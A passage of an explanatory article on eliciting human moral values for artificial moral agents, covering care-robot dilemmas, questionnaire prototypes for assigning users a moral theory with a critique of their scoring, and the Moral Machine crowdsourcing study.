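# Eliciting human moral values for artificial moral agents: questionnaires, crowdsourcing and machine learning

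## What value elicitation is and what a machine needs from it

An artificial moral agent is a software system or robot built to take moral considerations into account when it chooses an action. Such an agent needs moral values to act on. Value elicitation means obtaining these values from people's answers, choices or writing, in a form a machine can use. Both terms belong to machine ethics, the field that studies how to give machines the ability to make moral decisions.

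The term "moral agent" can suggest more than value elicitation needs. Rautenbach and Keet (2020), in *Toward equipping Artificial Moral Agents with multiple ethical theories*, describe moral agency as the ability to make a moral decision freely, with some understanding of what each available action means in its context. Philosophers have long argued about whether any machine could have that ability. Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006), in *Why Machine Ethics?*, set that question aside and asked only how to get artificial agents to act "as if they were moral agents". This is enough for value elicitation, because even a robot with no inner life has to do something when a patient pushes the pills away.

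### The care robot and the refused medication

A care robot reminds a patient to take her medicine, and she refuses. The robot can accept her decision or contact the doctor. Researchers in machine ethics have used many versions of this case for years. In *An approach for combining ethical principles with public opinion*, Awad, Anderson and colleagues (2020) name three things at stake: harm to the patient, benefit to the patient, and her autonomy, or right to decide for herself. They then vary the medicine. If it only relieves symptoms, accepting the refusal respects her autonomy, but she loses a benefit. If it prevents harm, accepting the refusal leaves her exposed to that harm. The robot has the same two options in both cases, but many people would choose differently between them depending on what the medicine does.

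Prima facie duties are obligations that hold unless a stronger one overrides them. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson treat a real dilemma as a case in which two or more of these duties conflict. Their example is a patient who asks a care robot for a fourth glass of wine.

Ramanayake and Nallur (2024), in *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants*, give the medication robot a third option. In their simulation, an elderly resident snoozes the reminder once and then acknowledges it, but the robot detects that she has not taken the medicine. It can report her to an off-site care worker at once, log the missed dose and reset the timer, or remind her again. A robot that keeps reminding her ends up doing the same as one that only logs the dose, even though another reminder looks like a good compromise.

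### Why designers ask people

Someone has to decide how much each of these things matters, and a designer could write the answer into the software. Ramanayake and Nallur did this for parts of their system. They scored an immediate report to the care worker as equal to disobeying the resident, and they gave logging the missed dose a positive autonomy score because they assumed the resident had meant to miss it. Both choices are defensible, but they are moral choices that engineering can't settle. A designer who pictured a forgetful resident would have scored the log entry quite differently. For other parts of the system, they asked an elder-care practitioner with more than ten years' experience to judge how acceptable each behaviour was.

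For a simple enough robot, programming the values in directly may be adequate. An article in Yale Scientific points out that while a caregiver robot's autonomy is limited, its designers can anticipate the situations it will meet and program the behaviour they want. When they can no longer foresee those situations, they need general principles, but the available ones leave too much undecided.

An obvious source of values for a machine is a moral theory, a general account of what makes actions right or wrong. Utilitarianism, for example, favours the action that does most for everyone's happiness. But Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, notes that no ethical theory is widely accepted, so there is no settled doctrine to implement. A machine that follows one theory is at odds with everyone who holds another. Rautenbach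 and Keet imagine a kitchen robot whose obese owner asks for yet another batch of chocolate muffins. A robot that follows egoism on the owner's behalf bakes them because the owner wants them, while a utilitarian robot refuses because of the cost to society's health care.

Official codes of ethics avoid choosing a moral theory, but they tend to be vague where values conflict. Awad and colleagues looked at the guidelines for automated vehicles written by a German committee formed in 2016. One rule prohibits offsetting victims against one another but then allows that programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable", so a manufacturer could use the rule to defend almost any design.

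Expectations also differ from place to place. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025) gives variation across time and cultures as a reason human values are hard to define for a machine. Ramanayake and Nallur cite an estimate that adapting a rule-based autonomous vehicle to one locality would take nearly 200 rules, ordered in a few different ways. The researchers who made the estimate wanted a nationwide consultation to write the rules. Repeating that consultation for every region, and again whenever attitudes shift, would be very expensive.

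Another problem is that people know more about right and wrong than they can put into words. Sivill (2019), in *Ethical and Statistical Considerations in Models of Moral Judgments*, reviews psychologists who hold that much moral behaviour is automatic, like the split-second decision to swerve a car. If so, designers cannot write down all of their own morality either. This also affects how to ask people about their values, since someone who cannot state a principle may still give a firm verdict on a case.

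Awad and colleagues favour asking the public, but they concede that irrelevant factors sway people, that a majority can impose its interests on a minority, and that the public may know too little about the problem to form a sensible opinion. They hope that clear, carefully designed questions will reduce these faults.

### Four things one can elicit

"Values" is a loose word, and elicitation tools go after four rather different things.

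One thing a machine could use is the person's moral theory. With it, the machine can work out a verdict for any case the theory covers, including cases nobody asked the person about. A utilitarian care robot would compare how each option affects everyone's welfare. A robot following Immanuel Kant, whose ethics demands respect for other people's capacity to choose, would lean towards accepting the refusal. A theory also takes up little storage. Rautenbach and Keet estimate that a model of one fits into a few kilobytes, whereas storing a person's moral views one by one could take gigabytes. But a machine can't always reach a verdict from a theory. Allen and colleagues complained in 2006 that philosophers' principles often recommend incompatible actions or none at all, and that an action's consequences have no natural end at which a program could stop counting them.

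The second target is a set of weights. A feature is a property of an option that the model counts, such as harm prevented or the number of lives saved, and its weight is a number that sets how much it counts for or against the option. With weights, a machine can score its options and choose the one with the highest score. In an invented example, a nurse's answers give autonomy a weight of 3, benefit 2 and preventing harm 4, and each option gets +1 for a value it serves and −1 for a value it sets back.

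| | Accept the refusal | Contact the doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine relieves symptoms | 3 − 2 = +1 | 2 − 3 = −1 |
| Medicine prevents harm | 3 − 4 = −1 | 4 − 3 = +1 |

With the same three weights, the robot leaves her alone over a painkiller but rings the doctor over a drug that prevents harm. Weights can also predict what people will choose. Sivill fitted a model of this type to data from a German virtual-reality driving experiment with 201 participants, and it predicted their choices with 82% accuracy. Such accuracy shows that the weights describe people's choices, but not whether those choices were good.

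The third target is a person's moral judgements, meaning verdicts on single cases, such as "wrong" or "the second option is better". These are the least processed material and, on their own, give no guidance on cases the person has not judged. A machine can extend them to new cases in several ways. It can copy the verdict from the most similar stored case, which is roughly how Ramanayake and Nallur's robot uses the practitioner's opinions. It can also learn from the judgements, either by fitting weights or by extracting a general rule, as Awad and colleagues do for the care robot.

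The fourth is stated values together with the reasons for them, as in "leave her be, it is her body". Reasons matter because different values can lead to the same behaviour, as *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (2025) points out. One relative may want the robot to accept the refusal out of respect for the patient, another because he distrusts the drug, and they will disagree once the drug changes. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (2024) proposes that software estimate which values each person puts first by interpreting the motivations people give for their choices.

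A machine cannot act on a word like "dignity" until someone connects it to facts the machine can detect. Dargasz shows one way to do this. Her simulated robot must deliver a parcel across a bridge, from which passers-by sometimes fall into the river. At first the robot ignores them. A "moral judge", which could be a group of people with a stake in the system, then tells it that a person in the water was a reason to attempt a rescue. The robot adds a rule linking that fact to a duty to attempt a rescue, and the rule applies whenever someone is in the water. In her prototype, though, the judge was software that followed fixed rules, so the experiment tested how the robot learns from reasons but not how well people would supply them.

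Some of the technical literature divides the subject differently. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a three-step scheme called value inference: find the values relevant to a society, estimate how each member ranks them, then derive a ranking for the whole society. The first two steps are value elicitation, and the third is aggregation, which means combining many people's judgements or weights into one decision or rule.

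### How four methods would approach the care robot

Suppose a hospital wants to know what its robot should do about refused medicine.

- With a questionnaire, it would put general statements to people, for example "It can be right to override someone's wishes for her own good", and have them mark how far they agree. The pattern of answers points to a moral theory.
- With a crowdsourced dilemma, it would show thousands of people online a vignette, meaning a short description of a situation written so that chosen details can be varied. Each visitor would make a pairwise comparison, choosing which of two options is morally better. The Moral Machine, a web game about self-driving cars, collected millions of judgements in this way.
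- A text classifier, which is a program that sorts passages into categories, needs no new answers. The hospital could run it over posts on a carers' forum and look for passages that appeal to autonomy, say, or to safety.
- In an interview, someone would ask what the robot should do and why, then press the answer: "Would you say the same if she had stopped taking all her medicines?" This is the most direct route to values with reasons.

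Researchers can also learn people's values by observing their behaviour, without asking them questions. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses inverse reinforcement learning, which works back from what people do to the goals that would explain it.

### Top-down and bottom-up design

Allen, Smit and Wallach (2005), in *Artificial Morality*, sorted approaches to building artificial moral agents into top-down, bottom-up and hybrid. In top-down design, the designer supplies a theory or a set of rules and the machine applies it. In bottom-up design, the machine learns from examples without a theory given in advance. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) gives Delphi as an example of bottom-up design. Delphi is a language model (a system trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce text)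 that learned to predict moral verdicts from 1.7 million annotations.

Ramanayake and Nallur argue that in a setting as complicated as elder care, it may be impossible to write rules for everything beforehand. They also say that nobody can guarantee a bottom-up system will learn ethical behaviour without an account of what ethical behaviour is. Seakgwa (2024), in *Developing a Tool for Eliciting Users' Moral Theories for Automated Moral Agents*, adds that systems without a moral theory leave open what to do when the machine acts in a way its user disagrees with. This criticism seems a little harsh, since a user can also endorse a theory in the abstract and then dislike what it recommends.

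Elicitation methods can fall anywhere on this line. A questionnaire that assigns a theory is near the top-down end, because people's answers determine which theory the machine applies. A text classifier or language model trained on people's judgements is at the bottom-up end. Weights from crowdsourced dilemmas are in between, because the designer chooses the features and people's answers determine only how much each one counts. If the designer leaves out "the patient is frightened" as a feature, no number of answers will give it a weight. Interviews could serve either end, depending on whether the interviewer is trying to identify a theory or collect examples.

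### What a tool has to do

Reliability is the degree to which an instrument gives consistent results for the same person. The hospital's questionnaire is unreliable if it classifies a nurse as a utilitarian the first time she fills it in and as a Kantian two weeks later, even though her views haven't changed.

Validity is the degree to which an instrument measures what it claims to measure. Suppose the vignette describes the doctor as "kind and experienced". People may choose to call him because that description appeals to them, and the hospital will wrongly record that they place little value on autonomy. They might well give the same answer every time, so the tool could be reliable but invalid.

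Genet is Rautenbach and Keet's model of an agent whose user selects its moral theory. Seakgwa listed requirements for it, starting with reliability and validity. Five others apply well beyond Genet.

- The result must stay accurate beyond the cases asked. The robot will meet refusals that no question described.
- People must be able to use the tool without training. Most patients have never heard of Kantianism and should not need to.
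- The tool must be automated, so that no expert has to sit beside each user and interpret the answers.
- It must cover several moral views. If every possible answer leads to some form of utilitarianism, the user has not been given a choice.
- It must be easy to extend when someone turns up whose view is missing.

Seakgwa also wants simple, unambiguous wording and no details that the tool does not measure. If a vignette mentions that the patient is rich or young, or has a criminal record, the answer may depend on that. Another of Seakgwa's requirements is that results map onto the categories of academic moral philosophy. This matters for Genet because it stores theories in those terms, but a robot that runs on weights could do without it.

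The demands can also conflict. Simple wording without the details makes it easier to see what drives an answer, but the robot has to deal with real patients, whose cases include those details. Questionnaires are particularly awkward to extend. Seakgwa points out that adding or removing even one item means rechecking the reliability and validity of the whole instrument, which takes expertise in psychological measurement that most people who would want to extend it lack.

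## Questionnaires that assign a person a moral theory

A questionnaire can only match people to moral theories that someone has already put into a form a machine can use. Rautenbach and Keet designed Genet to represent moral theories in such a form. Seakgwa then built three questionnaires to find out which of Genet's theories a user holds.

### How Genet stores a theory

Genet has three layers. The top layer is a template for moral theories in general. The middle layer holds base theories, such as utilitarianism, which fill in part of the template. The bottom layer holds theory instances, in which a particular person, family or company fills in the rest. Each instance is a small file with these settings:

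- The agent, meaning the person or group on whose behalf the machine reasons. Rautenbach and Keet imagine a smart home that detects violence between the parents. It may call the police if its agent is the family, but perhaps not if its agent is the violent husband.
- The kinds of being that count morally, chosen from humans, other animals, nature and other sentient beings.
- Whether consequences or the actions themselves decide what is right.
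- Two thresholds, given as percentages, for how seriously to take a request from someone who is drunk or medicated, or who is under strain from something like a bereavement.
- A list of principles. Each has a short label such as "lie", a mark for good or bad, and a note of whether it concerns the agent, other beings or both.

Rautenbach and Keet filled in the template for four theories.

| Theory | What decides | Who counts | Principles |
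|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | Consequences | Humans | Satisfy five kinds of human need, for everyone |
| Egoism | Consequences | Humans | Satisfy the same five needs, for the agent only |
| Divine command theory (an action is right if God wills it) | Actions | Humans, other animals, nature | Six rules drawn from the Ten Commandments |
| Kantianism | Actions | Humans | Act only in ways that everyone could; never treat people as mere means |

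Users can adjust some of the theories. A utilitarian may delete one of the needs, such as love, but may not add any. A Christian may add principles but not delete them, and a Kantian may not change anything.

Rautenbach and Keet tried the format on a case called Mia the alcoholic. Mia is injured, depends on a care robot, and drunkenly orders it to bring her another drink. If she is an egoist, obeying her satisfies her need for esteem. But if she is 85% drunk and has set her threshold at 30%, her request carries no weight, and the robot refuses because the drink would harm her body. Utilitarianism gives the same result because nobody else is involved. Under Kantianism, the robot has to serve her, since refusing would treat her as a means to its own goal of healing her. The commandments don't mention drink, so under divine command theory the robot follows the manufacturer's default.

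The Kantian verdict is open to doubt because Mia's Kantian file also has a drunkenness threshold, set at 50%. She is well over it, but the argument for serving her leaves it out. Rautenbach and Keet also worked these arguments out on paper, without a running robot. Still, the case shows that misclassifying a user can change what the robot does, since Mia would get the drink if a questionnaire wrongly classified her as a Kantian.

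Genet provides no way to find out which theory Mia holds. Rautenbach and Keet recognise that most people live without explicitly following an ethical theory, or even knowing that such theories exist. They sketched how a questionnaire might work but left it for later research. In the sketch, a user who cares more about intentions than consequences is neither a utilitarian nor an egoist. If she also doesn't believe in God, divine command theory is ruled out, which leaves Kantianism. Two answers are enough to assign her a theory, but elimination assigns one to every user, including those who hold none, and she may never have accepted anything Kantian.

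### Scales from psychology

One of Seakgwa's prototypes joins three psychological scales. Each scale is a set of statements that people rate for agreement, and the ratings are combined into a score. The software presents 34 statements in all.

Nine of the statements come from the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, which Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2017) developed in *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* to measure utilitarian leanings. People rate each statement from 1 to 7. One is that we should feel obliged to give a kidney to someone who needs it, and another is that torturing an innocent person is permissible if it would stop a bomb from killing hundreds. A five-statement scale, rated from 1 to 9, measures belief that morality comes from God. One of its statements is "Acts that are immoral are immoral because God forbids them."

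The egoism scale, which has twenty statements rated from 1 to 5, fits its purpose less well. It seems to measure cynicism as much as philosophical egoism, the view that each person ought to pursue his or her own interests. The statement "It is okay to break the law if you don't get caught" is at least close to egoism, but a pessimistic utilitarian could also agree with "You sometimes can't help but wonder if anything is worthwhile".

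There is no scale for Kantianism, so Seakgwa treats a low utilitarianism score as a sign of deontology, the family of theories, including Kantianism, on which some acts are wrong whatever good they do. This follows a rule that Kahane and colleagues used to separate utilitarians from deontologists. The inference is shaky for a robot, though, because a person who rejects all nine statements may just be unwilling to make sacrifices such as donating a kidney.

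To compare scales of different lengths, the software divides a person's mean rating by the highest possible rating. It then applies five rules, including cutoffs of 50% for utilitarianism and divine command theory and 25% for egoism. Seakgwa set the egoism cutoff lower because people in the original study of that scale had a low average score.

The percentages are misleading because the ratings start at 1, not 0. The table shows the percentage someone would get by giving only the lowest answer, or only the neutral one, on a scale without reversed statements (own calculation).

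| Scale | Lowest answer throughout | Neutral answer throughout | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism, 1 to 7 | 14% | 57% | 50% |
| Divine authority, 1 to 9 | 11% | 56% | 50% |
| Egoism, 1 to 5 | 20% | 60% | 25% |

A person with no opinion is therefore above every cut, and scores highest on egoism. Even the strongest possible rejection of egoism scores only 5 points below the cut. A person reaches 25% by giving the lowest rating to fifteen of the twenty statements and the next lowest to the other five. Subtracting the lowest possible rating from both the answer and the maximum before dividing would fix this. A 4 out of 7 would then become (4 − 1)/(7 − 1), or 50%, and the lowest answer would become 0%.

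Reversed statements, where agreement counts against the theory, cause the opposite distortion. The divine authority scale has one, about living righteously without knowing God's laws, and Seakgwa's software subtracts its rating from the total. A believer who gives the most devout answer to all five statements therefore gets (9 + 9 + 9 + 9 − 1)/5 = 7, or 78%, and someone who gives the neutral answer to all five gets 33% (own arithmetic). The usual method is to reverse the rating before adding it, so that 1 becomes 9.

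The software classified one of the three people who tried this prototype as a utilitarian. That person scored 58.7% for utilitarianism, barely above the 57.1% that neutral answers would give.

Seakgwa's scoring also hides what sort of utilitarian someone is. Users of the *Oxford Utilitarianism Scale* are instructed to compute two separate means. Five statements measure impartial beneficence, which is equal concern for everyone's welfare, including strangers'. The other four measure instrumental harm, which is willingness to hurt some people to help a larger number. Seakgwa merged the two, citing critics who think the division unnecessary.

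Merging the beneficence and harm statements into one score can give people with opposite views the same result. In an invented case, Ana rates every beneficence statement 6 and every harm statement 2, so she would give up a kidney but wouldn't torture anyone. Ben rates the beneficence statements 2 and the harm statements 7, so he would torture the suspect but wouldn't give up a kidney. Ana's total is 5 × 6 + 4 × 2 = 38, and Ben's is 5 × 2 + 4 × 7 = 38. Both get a mean of 4.2 and a score of 60%, so both pass the cut for utilitarianism.

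### Scenarios scored for values

Another prototype uses a person's values to assign them a moral theory. It builds on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which measures how much weight a person gives to care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Sanctity covers the sense that some acts are degrading or impure even if they hurt nobody. Researchers also use these five to label values in text. Seakgwa lists liberty as a sixth value, but the thesis's appendix contains no scenarios for it and the scoring formula leaves it out. This omission is a problem for a care robot because liberty is the value closest to a patient's right to refuse medicine.

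People rate short vignettes from 1 to 5. Seakgwa took the vignettes from an existing set based on the questionnaire and rewrote them as value scenarios, which ask people to imagine that a new technology has become widespread. In one, a social media site for pets has caught on, and the user sees a video of a man whipping his pony for breaking out of its pen. The rewriting sometimes changes the moral question. The original vignette about a footballer shouting at his coach is a fair test of respect for authority, but Seakgwa's version puts the footballer in a video game played for money, where it is hard to say how much respect anyone owes a coach.

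The software averages the ratings for each value and combines the averages into a dilemma score, D. This predicts how far the person would accept sacrificing one life to save several:

D = 3.25 − 0.21C − 0.09F + 0.04L − 0.04A − 0.16S

The letters stand for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The weights come from a 2015 study by Crone and Laham, who used people's values to predict their responses to sacrificial dilemmas. One of Seakgwa's participants scored 4.83 for care, 4.0 for fairness, 2.4 for loyalty, 2.6 for authority and 3.4 for sanctity. That gives 3.25 − 1.014 − 0.360 + 0.096 − 0.104 − 0.544 = 1.32. This is below the cutoff of 1.58, so the software classified the participant as a deontologist.

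A formula of this type has to return the average dilemma score when someone with average values goes in. Seakgwa cites averages of 3.46 for care, 3.33 for fairness, 2.42 for loyalty, 2.74 for authority and 2.40 for sanctity, and an average dilemma score of 2.70. (The thesis is unclear about which of the first two figures belongs to care, but swapping them moves D by less than 0.02.) With these numbers the formula gives

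3.25 − 0.727 − 0.300 + 0.097 − 0.110 − 0.384 = 1.83

which is 0.87 too low. The constant at the front should be about 4.12 (own arithmetic).

The mistake probably explains why Seakgwa lowered the cut by one standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread), from 2.70 to 1.58, after finding that the original cut produced implausibly few utilitarians. The original cut was the supposed average, but by the thesis's own account the highest possible D is 2.95, so 2.70 was almost impossible to reach. If the constant were corrected and the cut restored to 2.70, a participant who scored 1.64 would change from utilitarian to deontologist.

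Other rules in this prototype have similar problems. To count as a divine command theorist, a person must score at least one standard deviation above average on loyalty, authority and sanctity. The thesis gives the standard deviation for authority as 2.74, the same as the average. This is probably an error, but if the software used it, the authority threshold was 5.48 on a scale that stops at 5. The egoism rule subtracts the standard deviation, which would put its authority threshold at zero. Nobody was likely to satisfy either rule, and none of the nine people who used the prototype did. One of the nine had a D of 2.16, the highest in the group and well above 1.58, yet the thesis lists that person as a deontologist.

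### Thought experiments with a choice of principle

The remaining prototype is much simpler. People read thought experiments and, for each one, choose which of four principles they would apply. Each principle represents one of Genet's base theories, and the prototype assigns people the theory whose principle they choose most often.

Some of the cases are famous, such as the runaway trolley that will kill five workers unless someone diverts it towards one, and others are new. In one, Lisa is hurrying to the bank because hackers are draining her account at $200 a minute, when she passes a pond full of drowning children. She can save 30 of them before she is bankrupt. In another, a death cult will kill a kidnapped child unless the user renounces God. The thesis gives the number of thought experiments as eight in one place and six in another. Its appendix lists six, and the scores are out of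 six.

If two or three theories tie, the software shows the user cases where he or she applied each theory and asks which case involves the most important moral decision. The theory the user applied in that case gets an extra point. If there is still a tie, the software tells the user that it could not identify a theory. Of the three prototypes, only this one has the merit of a described procedure for ending without an answer.

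Seakgwa adapted the idea from a study by Verheyen and Peterson, who asked people to rate how morally similar pairs of cases were and to say which principle fitted each case. Their method produces a map of a person's moral views. Genet needs a single label, so Seakgwa dropped the similarity ratings and kept the count of how often a person chose each principle.

Assigning a theory by counting choices loses much of the information in a person's answers. One participant chose the deontological principle three times, the utilitarian one twice and the egoist one once. The software called that person a deontologist, the same label it gave someone who had chosen deontology four times. The wording is also a problem. Anyone who wants the Kantian option has to choose the principle that an action is right if it is "universally willable" and respects the rational autonomy of others, although the tool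 was meant to spare people this kind of language.

### What the trial found

Seakgwa recruited computer science students at the University of Cape Town and members of a mailing list for South African philosophers. Forty people started and 20 finished, of whom 17 were students and 3 were philosophers. The software randomly assigned each person one of three prototypes. Of those who finished, 3 used the scales, 9 the scenarios and 8 the thought experiments. The software labelled 12 of them utilitarians, 6 deontologists and 2 egoists.

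People found the prototypes easy enough to use. On a standard usability questionnaire, where a score above 68 is acceptable, the scales scored 79.2, the scenarios 71.4 and the thought experiments 73.1. The differences were too small to be meaningful.

To check validity, Seakgwa also had the participants rate how much they agreed with a plain-language description of each theory and judge seven new scenarios. If the labels are valid, someone with a high utilitarianism score should agree with its description and judge the new scenarios as a utilitarian would.

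Seakgwa computed 24 correlations between the prototypes' scores and these checks. A correlation of 1 means that two scores rise together perfectly, 0 that they have no linear relation, and −1 that one falls as the other rises. Only two of the 24 were statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would produce a result so strong less than 5% of the time. Chance alone would produce about one such result among 24 correlations.

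One of the two correlations was a perfect 1.0, between the divine authority scale and the religious scenarios. It was calculated from three people, two of whom had the same scores as each other on both measures. The three people therefore make only two points on a graph, and a straight line always passes through two points. The correlation had to be 1 or −1 unless the third person matched the other two on one of the measures.

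The other significant result was that, among the nine people who used the scenarios, those with higher dilemma scores agreed more with the description of utilitarianism (a correlation of 0.80). The wrong constant in the formula does not affect this correlation, because it shifts everyone's score equally. But the dilemma scores correlated only weakly (0.17) with how utilitarian people's judgements of the new scenarios were. With nine people, neither figure is precise. If the pattern is real, the prototype measured what people say they believe but not how they judge cases, which is at least as important for a robot.

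The two checks agreed poorly with each other for some theories. Across all twenty participants, Seakgwa found a correlation between them of 0.67 for divine command theory and 0.44 for egoism, but only 0.04 for deontology and −0.04 for utilitarianism. So agreeing with a description of utilitarianism did not predict how a participant would judge the utilitarian cases. For deontology and utilitarianism, neither check can show much about whether the questionnaire is accurate.

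The two specialists in moral philosophy could name their own views, which provided another check on the software's labels. One said they were probably a permissive sort of rule utilitarian, and the other said they held a utilitarian version of virtue ethics or the ethics of care. The software had classified both as utilitarians, the nearest label it had. But it gave that label to more than half of all participants, so these two matches are only weak evidence that it classifies people accurately.

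### Cronbach's alpha

Seakgwa also asked whether the statements within each scale hang together, using a statistic called Cronbach's alpha. It compares how much people's answers vary on each statement with how much their totals vary. For k statements,

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the variances of the single statements / variance of the totals)

If people who agree with one statement tend to agree with the others, the totals spread widely and alpha is close to 1. Researchers usually want at least 0.7. If four nurses rate one statement 1, 2, 4 and 5, and a second one 2, 2, 4 and 4, alpha is 0.92. If they instead rate the second statement 4, 4, 2 and 2, their totals are nearly the same and alpha drops to −12. A negative alpha means that people who agree with one statement tend to disagree with another, or that someone forgot to reverse the scores for a statement worded in the opposite direction.

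Seakgwa's alphas varied widely. The Oxford scale's alpha was −1.42 overall, 0.85 for its instrumental harm statements and −1.70 for its beneficence statements. Among the value scenarios, fairness and loyalty reached 0.81 but authority only 0.21. None of the theories in the thought-experiment prototype reached 0.7. The figures for the scales come from three people, and the plausible range for the Oxford scale, −10.76 to 0.94, is compatible with almost any conclusion about its reliability. Software faults also deleted an answer from each person who used the scales or the scenarios.

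Seakgwa interprets low alphas as a sign that participants gave contradictory answers and so may have had no single theory. Alpha is a poor test of this because it depends on differences between people. Three convinced utilitarians who all answer 6 or 7 could easily produce a low alpha. A high alpha wouldn't show that participants held a single theory either, since cynicism, piety or anything else that makes a person answer the statements similarly can also produce one.

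### How much twenty people can show

Even a group this small can show that a person's label can fail to match their answers. One of the three people who used the scales got the label "utilitarian" but scored 90% on the religious scenarios and 56% on the utilitarian ones. Whatever the scenarios measure, the label would have been a bad guide to that person's answers. The trial also exposed several broken rules and software faults.

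The groups of three, eight and nine people were too small to rank the prototypes, or to show that they are equally inaccurate, as the thesis's abstract describes them. Seakgwa calculated that a study needs about 10 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.8, and 13 or 14 for one of 0.7. But in the original research on the Oxford scale, with 960 people, the correlations with similar checks were no higher than 0.40. By the same formula, detecting a correlation of 0.40 takes about 47 people per prototype (own arithmetic). The participants, students and philosophers in South Africa, also don't represent patients in general, particularly as the original scales had been validated on North Americans and Europeans.

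### Do people hold one moral theory?

Seakgwa suspects that the task was impossible because people without philosophical training don't have one preferred moral theory. Twenty participants are too few to establish that, but the Oxford scale offers stronger support because it was never meant to identify anyone's moral theory.

Kahane and colleagues think that lay people have utilitarian tendencies, meaning that their judgements resemble a utilitarian's to some degree and in some respects, even though they don't apply utilitarianism or anything like it. Hardly anyone outside philosophy is a full utilitarian, because the theory requires people to count a stranger's welfare equally with their own child's, and to kill an innocent person whenever that does more good overall.

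Kahane and colleagues also explain why asking people which theory they endorse doesn't work. People often can't tell which features of a case influenced their judgment, and general principles sound better than their consequences. Many people like the idea of promoting everyone's happiness until they hear that it could mean killing a patient and using his organs to save five others. Kahane and colleagues cite research in which lay people who endorsed utilitarian principles did not tend to reject the opposing deontological ones. Someone who accepts both kinds of principle would give high ratings to several of Seakgwa's descriptions, and some participants did.

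Their most awkward finding for a tool like Genet's is that impartial beneficence and instrumental harm were independent in the general population. People with more empathic concern scored higher on beneficence and lower on harm. Acceptance of harm was associated with mild psychopathic traits, and beneficence with being more religious. Among moral philosophers, however, the two were closely associated, as one would expect if utilitarianism connects the two ideas and most people have never adopted it. A label that fits a philosopher can therefore mislead when the software gives it to a patient.

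Seakgwa merged the two scores because Conway and colleagues had argued in 2018 that people who approve of sacrificing one person to save many do so partly out of concern for the greater good. But even if they are right about sacrificial dilemmas, Ana and Ben still want different things from a robot. By contrast, Everett and Kahane argued in *Switching tracks* (2020) that sacrificial dilemmas capture only one point at which utilitarianism conflicts with common sense, so they proposed a model with several dimensions.

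Some people may still live by one theory. A devout believer who looks to scripture for every decision is fairly close to a divine command theorist. This may help explain why Seakgwa's two checks agreed best on divine command theory, though Seakgwa attributes the agreement to how firmly the respondents rejected it. People may be more consistent about which theories they reject than about which one they hold.

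### What a designer could do instead

If people have tendencies, it makes sense to keep the scores and drop the label. A robot could store Ana's two means, 6 for beneficence and 2 for harm, and put effort into strangers' welfare while ruling out options that hurt one person to help others. Genet can't do this yet because its principles have no weights. When two principles conflict, it can only report the conflict to the user. Rautenbach and Keet suggest adding weights for such cases.

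A designer who needs to label people can at least require the top theory to beat the others by a set margin, as Seakgwa proposes. Of the three people who used the scales, one scored 63% for utilitarianism and 34% for egoism, the next highest. Another person's two highest scores were 58.7% and 57.0%. With a margin of 10 points, the first would still be labelled a utilitarian, while the second would get no label and could answer more questions.

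Questions closer to the robot's work would probably help most. None of the nine statements on the Oxford scale is about overriding a person's wishes for her own good, which is what the care robot must decide whether to do when a patient refuses her medicine. A hospital could know someone's views on torture and kidney donation and still not know what that person thinks the robot should do.

Seakgwa's more modest defense of Genet is that a robot that even roughly matches each user's leanings might please more people than one that applies a single theory to everyone. This is plausible, but Seakgwa did not test it. A test would have to compare a robot that adapts with one that has a fixed theory. It would also need better labels than these, since a robot that applies utilitarianism to everyone could easily do less harm than one that mistakes Mia for a Kantian.

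## Crowdsourced dilemmas and what they measure

Researchers use crowdsourced dilemmas to infer how much each feature of a case matters from many people's verdicts on concrete cases, without relying on a moral theory. In the best-known example, the Moral Machine, players decide what a self-driving car should do when its brakes have failed. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported 39.61 million decisions from players in 233 countries and territories. Many later driving studies either copy this design or try to fix its flaws.

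### How the game works

A player sees two pictures of the same crash, one in which the car stays on course and one in which it swerves, and somebody dies in both. In one dilemma, staying on course kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal, while swerving kills the man, woman and boy in the car. The player clicks on the preferred outcome. A button brings up a written description for anyone who can't tell what the figures represent.

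The dilemmas vary nine factors. Six concern who the victims are and three concern the situation.

| Factor | The two sides |
|---|---|
| Species | Humans or pets |
| Number | More characters or fewer |
| Age | Younger or older |
| Gender | Women or men |
| Fitness | Fit or large |
| Social status | Higher or lower |
| Intervention | Stay on course or swerve |
| Relation to the car | Pedestrians or passengers |
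| Law | Crossing legally or illegally |

Each session has 13 dilemmas, two about each of the six character factors and one that is entirely random. For an age dilemma, the software draws between one and five pairs, such as a girl and a woman or a man and an elderly man, and puts the younger of each pair on one side, so the two sides match in number and gender. It then randomly chooses which group is in the car's path, whether one group is inside the car, and whether the pedestrians have a green light. There are about 26 million possible dilemmas, so hardly anyone sees the same one twice.

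After 13 dilemmas, the game shows players how their choices compare with everyone else's and gives them an optional survey about age, gender, income, education, politics and religion. About 2.3 million people played, making an average of roughly 17 decisions each (own calculation), and 492,921 of them filled in the survey.

The random draws make the answers usable. If the elderly characters always crossed on red, nobody could tell whether players spared them less often because of their age or because they were jaywalking. When young and old characters jaywalk equally often, the effect of jaywalking cancels out in a comparison of the two groups.

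### Conjoint analysis

Conjoint analysis estimates how much each feature of an option matters from choices between options that differ in several features at once. Political scientists use it to study voters, who never get to choose a candidate's tax policy separately from the candidate. The Moral Machine follows the version that Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto set out in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*. Its main result is a number called the average marginal component effect, which for age is

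effect = P(spared, if younger) − P(spared, if older)

where P is a probability averaged over all the other factors. In an invented example, players spare the young in 89% of dilemmas where only the young are crossing legally, and in 60% where only the old are. If the two kinds of dilemma are equally common, the average is 74.5%.

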